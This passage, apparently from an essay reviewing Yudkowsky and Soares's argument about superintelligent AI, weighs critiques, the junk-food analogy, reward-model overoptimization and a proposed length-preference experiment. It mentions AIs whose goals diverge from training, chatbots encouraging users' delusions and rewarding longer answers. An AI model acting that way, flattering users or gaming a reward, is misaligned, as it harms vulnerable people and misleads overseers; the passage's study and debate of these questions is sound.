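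Their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is only partly right. Soares says that ordinary helpfulness can't show whether an AI has good values or strange drives, because either kind of AI would be helpful in situations like those in training. He expects the two to differ in unusual situations. That makes his theory testable, provided that good behaviour there counts against it as much as bad behaviour counts for it.

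Less hostile reviewers also find gaps in the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that a superintelligent AI with its own long-term goals would be extremely dangerous, but says the book barely argues that a superintelligent AI must have such goals. An AI without them might respond strongly to an unfamiliar option but never seek it out. Reading the book did not resolve the reviewer's uncertainty about whether developers could shape an AI's wants. A review in Lawfare likewise treats how hard it is to align AI with human wishes as an open question.

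### A reward score and a system's own preferences

The evidence about reward models bears only indirectly on this argument. In the junk-food comparison, natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, while the people themselves want things like sweetness. A reward model's score corresponds to the number of descendants, because it determines which behaviour training strengthens. Any preferences the trained system has correspond to the liking for sweetness.

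The taste for junk food is a case of a learner's preferences departing from the measure that shaped them. Overoptimization is a different problem, in which the measure itself departs from what people want. For example, if a reward model's score keeps rising with length, a chatbot trained on it may learn to write long answers. That wouldn't show that the chatbot wants length or would go out of its way to get it.

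The supplement uses an informal online poll to illustrate how far preferences can depart from evolution's measure. Yudkowsky and Soares asked people whether they would pay $1 for a million children to be born, each with one of their chromosomes. People have 46 chromosomes, so by evolution's measure this is worth about 21,739 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll seriously, and some people may have declined because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

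For a chatbot, the separation comes partly from how training works. After reinforcement learning ends, the language model can run without the reward model. It need not contain a copy of the reward model's scoring rule or a preference for high scores.

The language model also learns only from the answers it writes during training. Suppose the starting model would give a certain strange answer once in a trillion attempts, and training includes ten million attempts. The answer then has about a one in 100,000 chance of ever coming up, so the reward model's score for it, however high, will almost certainly have no direct effect. Training could still approach such an answer gradually by first making similar answers more common, just as it can make answers longer little by little.

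Soares distinguishes a badly chosen target from a system that ends up pursuing something other than its target. He considers the second problem more pressing but admits that the two are hard to separate in practice. When asked, chatbots say that someone showing signs of psychosis should get sleep, yet in long conversations they have encouraged such people's delusions. The supplement suggests that the chatbots may have goals other than friendliness, but it allows that they might fail to use what they know many hours into a conversation. A habit of agreeing with the user could also produce this behaviour.

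A choice test could help to separate habit from preference. A researcher would train a language model against a reward model that overrates length, then freeze the language model's weights. For each new task, the language model could choose between a form that allows 200 words and one that allows 2,000, with no reward for either. It would sometimes have to solve an extra puzzle to get the longer form. Regularly solving the puzzle would suggest a preference for length, whereas writing long answers only when the form allowed them could be habit. A control model, trained with a reward model that ignores length, would show whether the choice came from the training or from an assumption that longer forms suit harder tasks.
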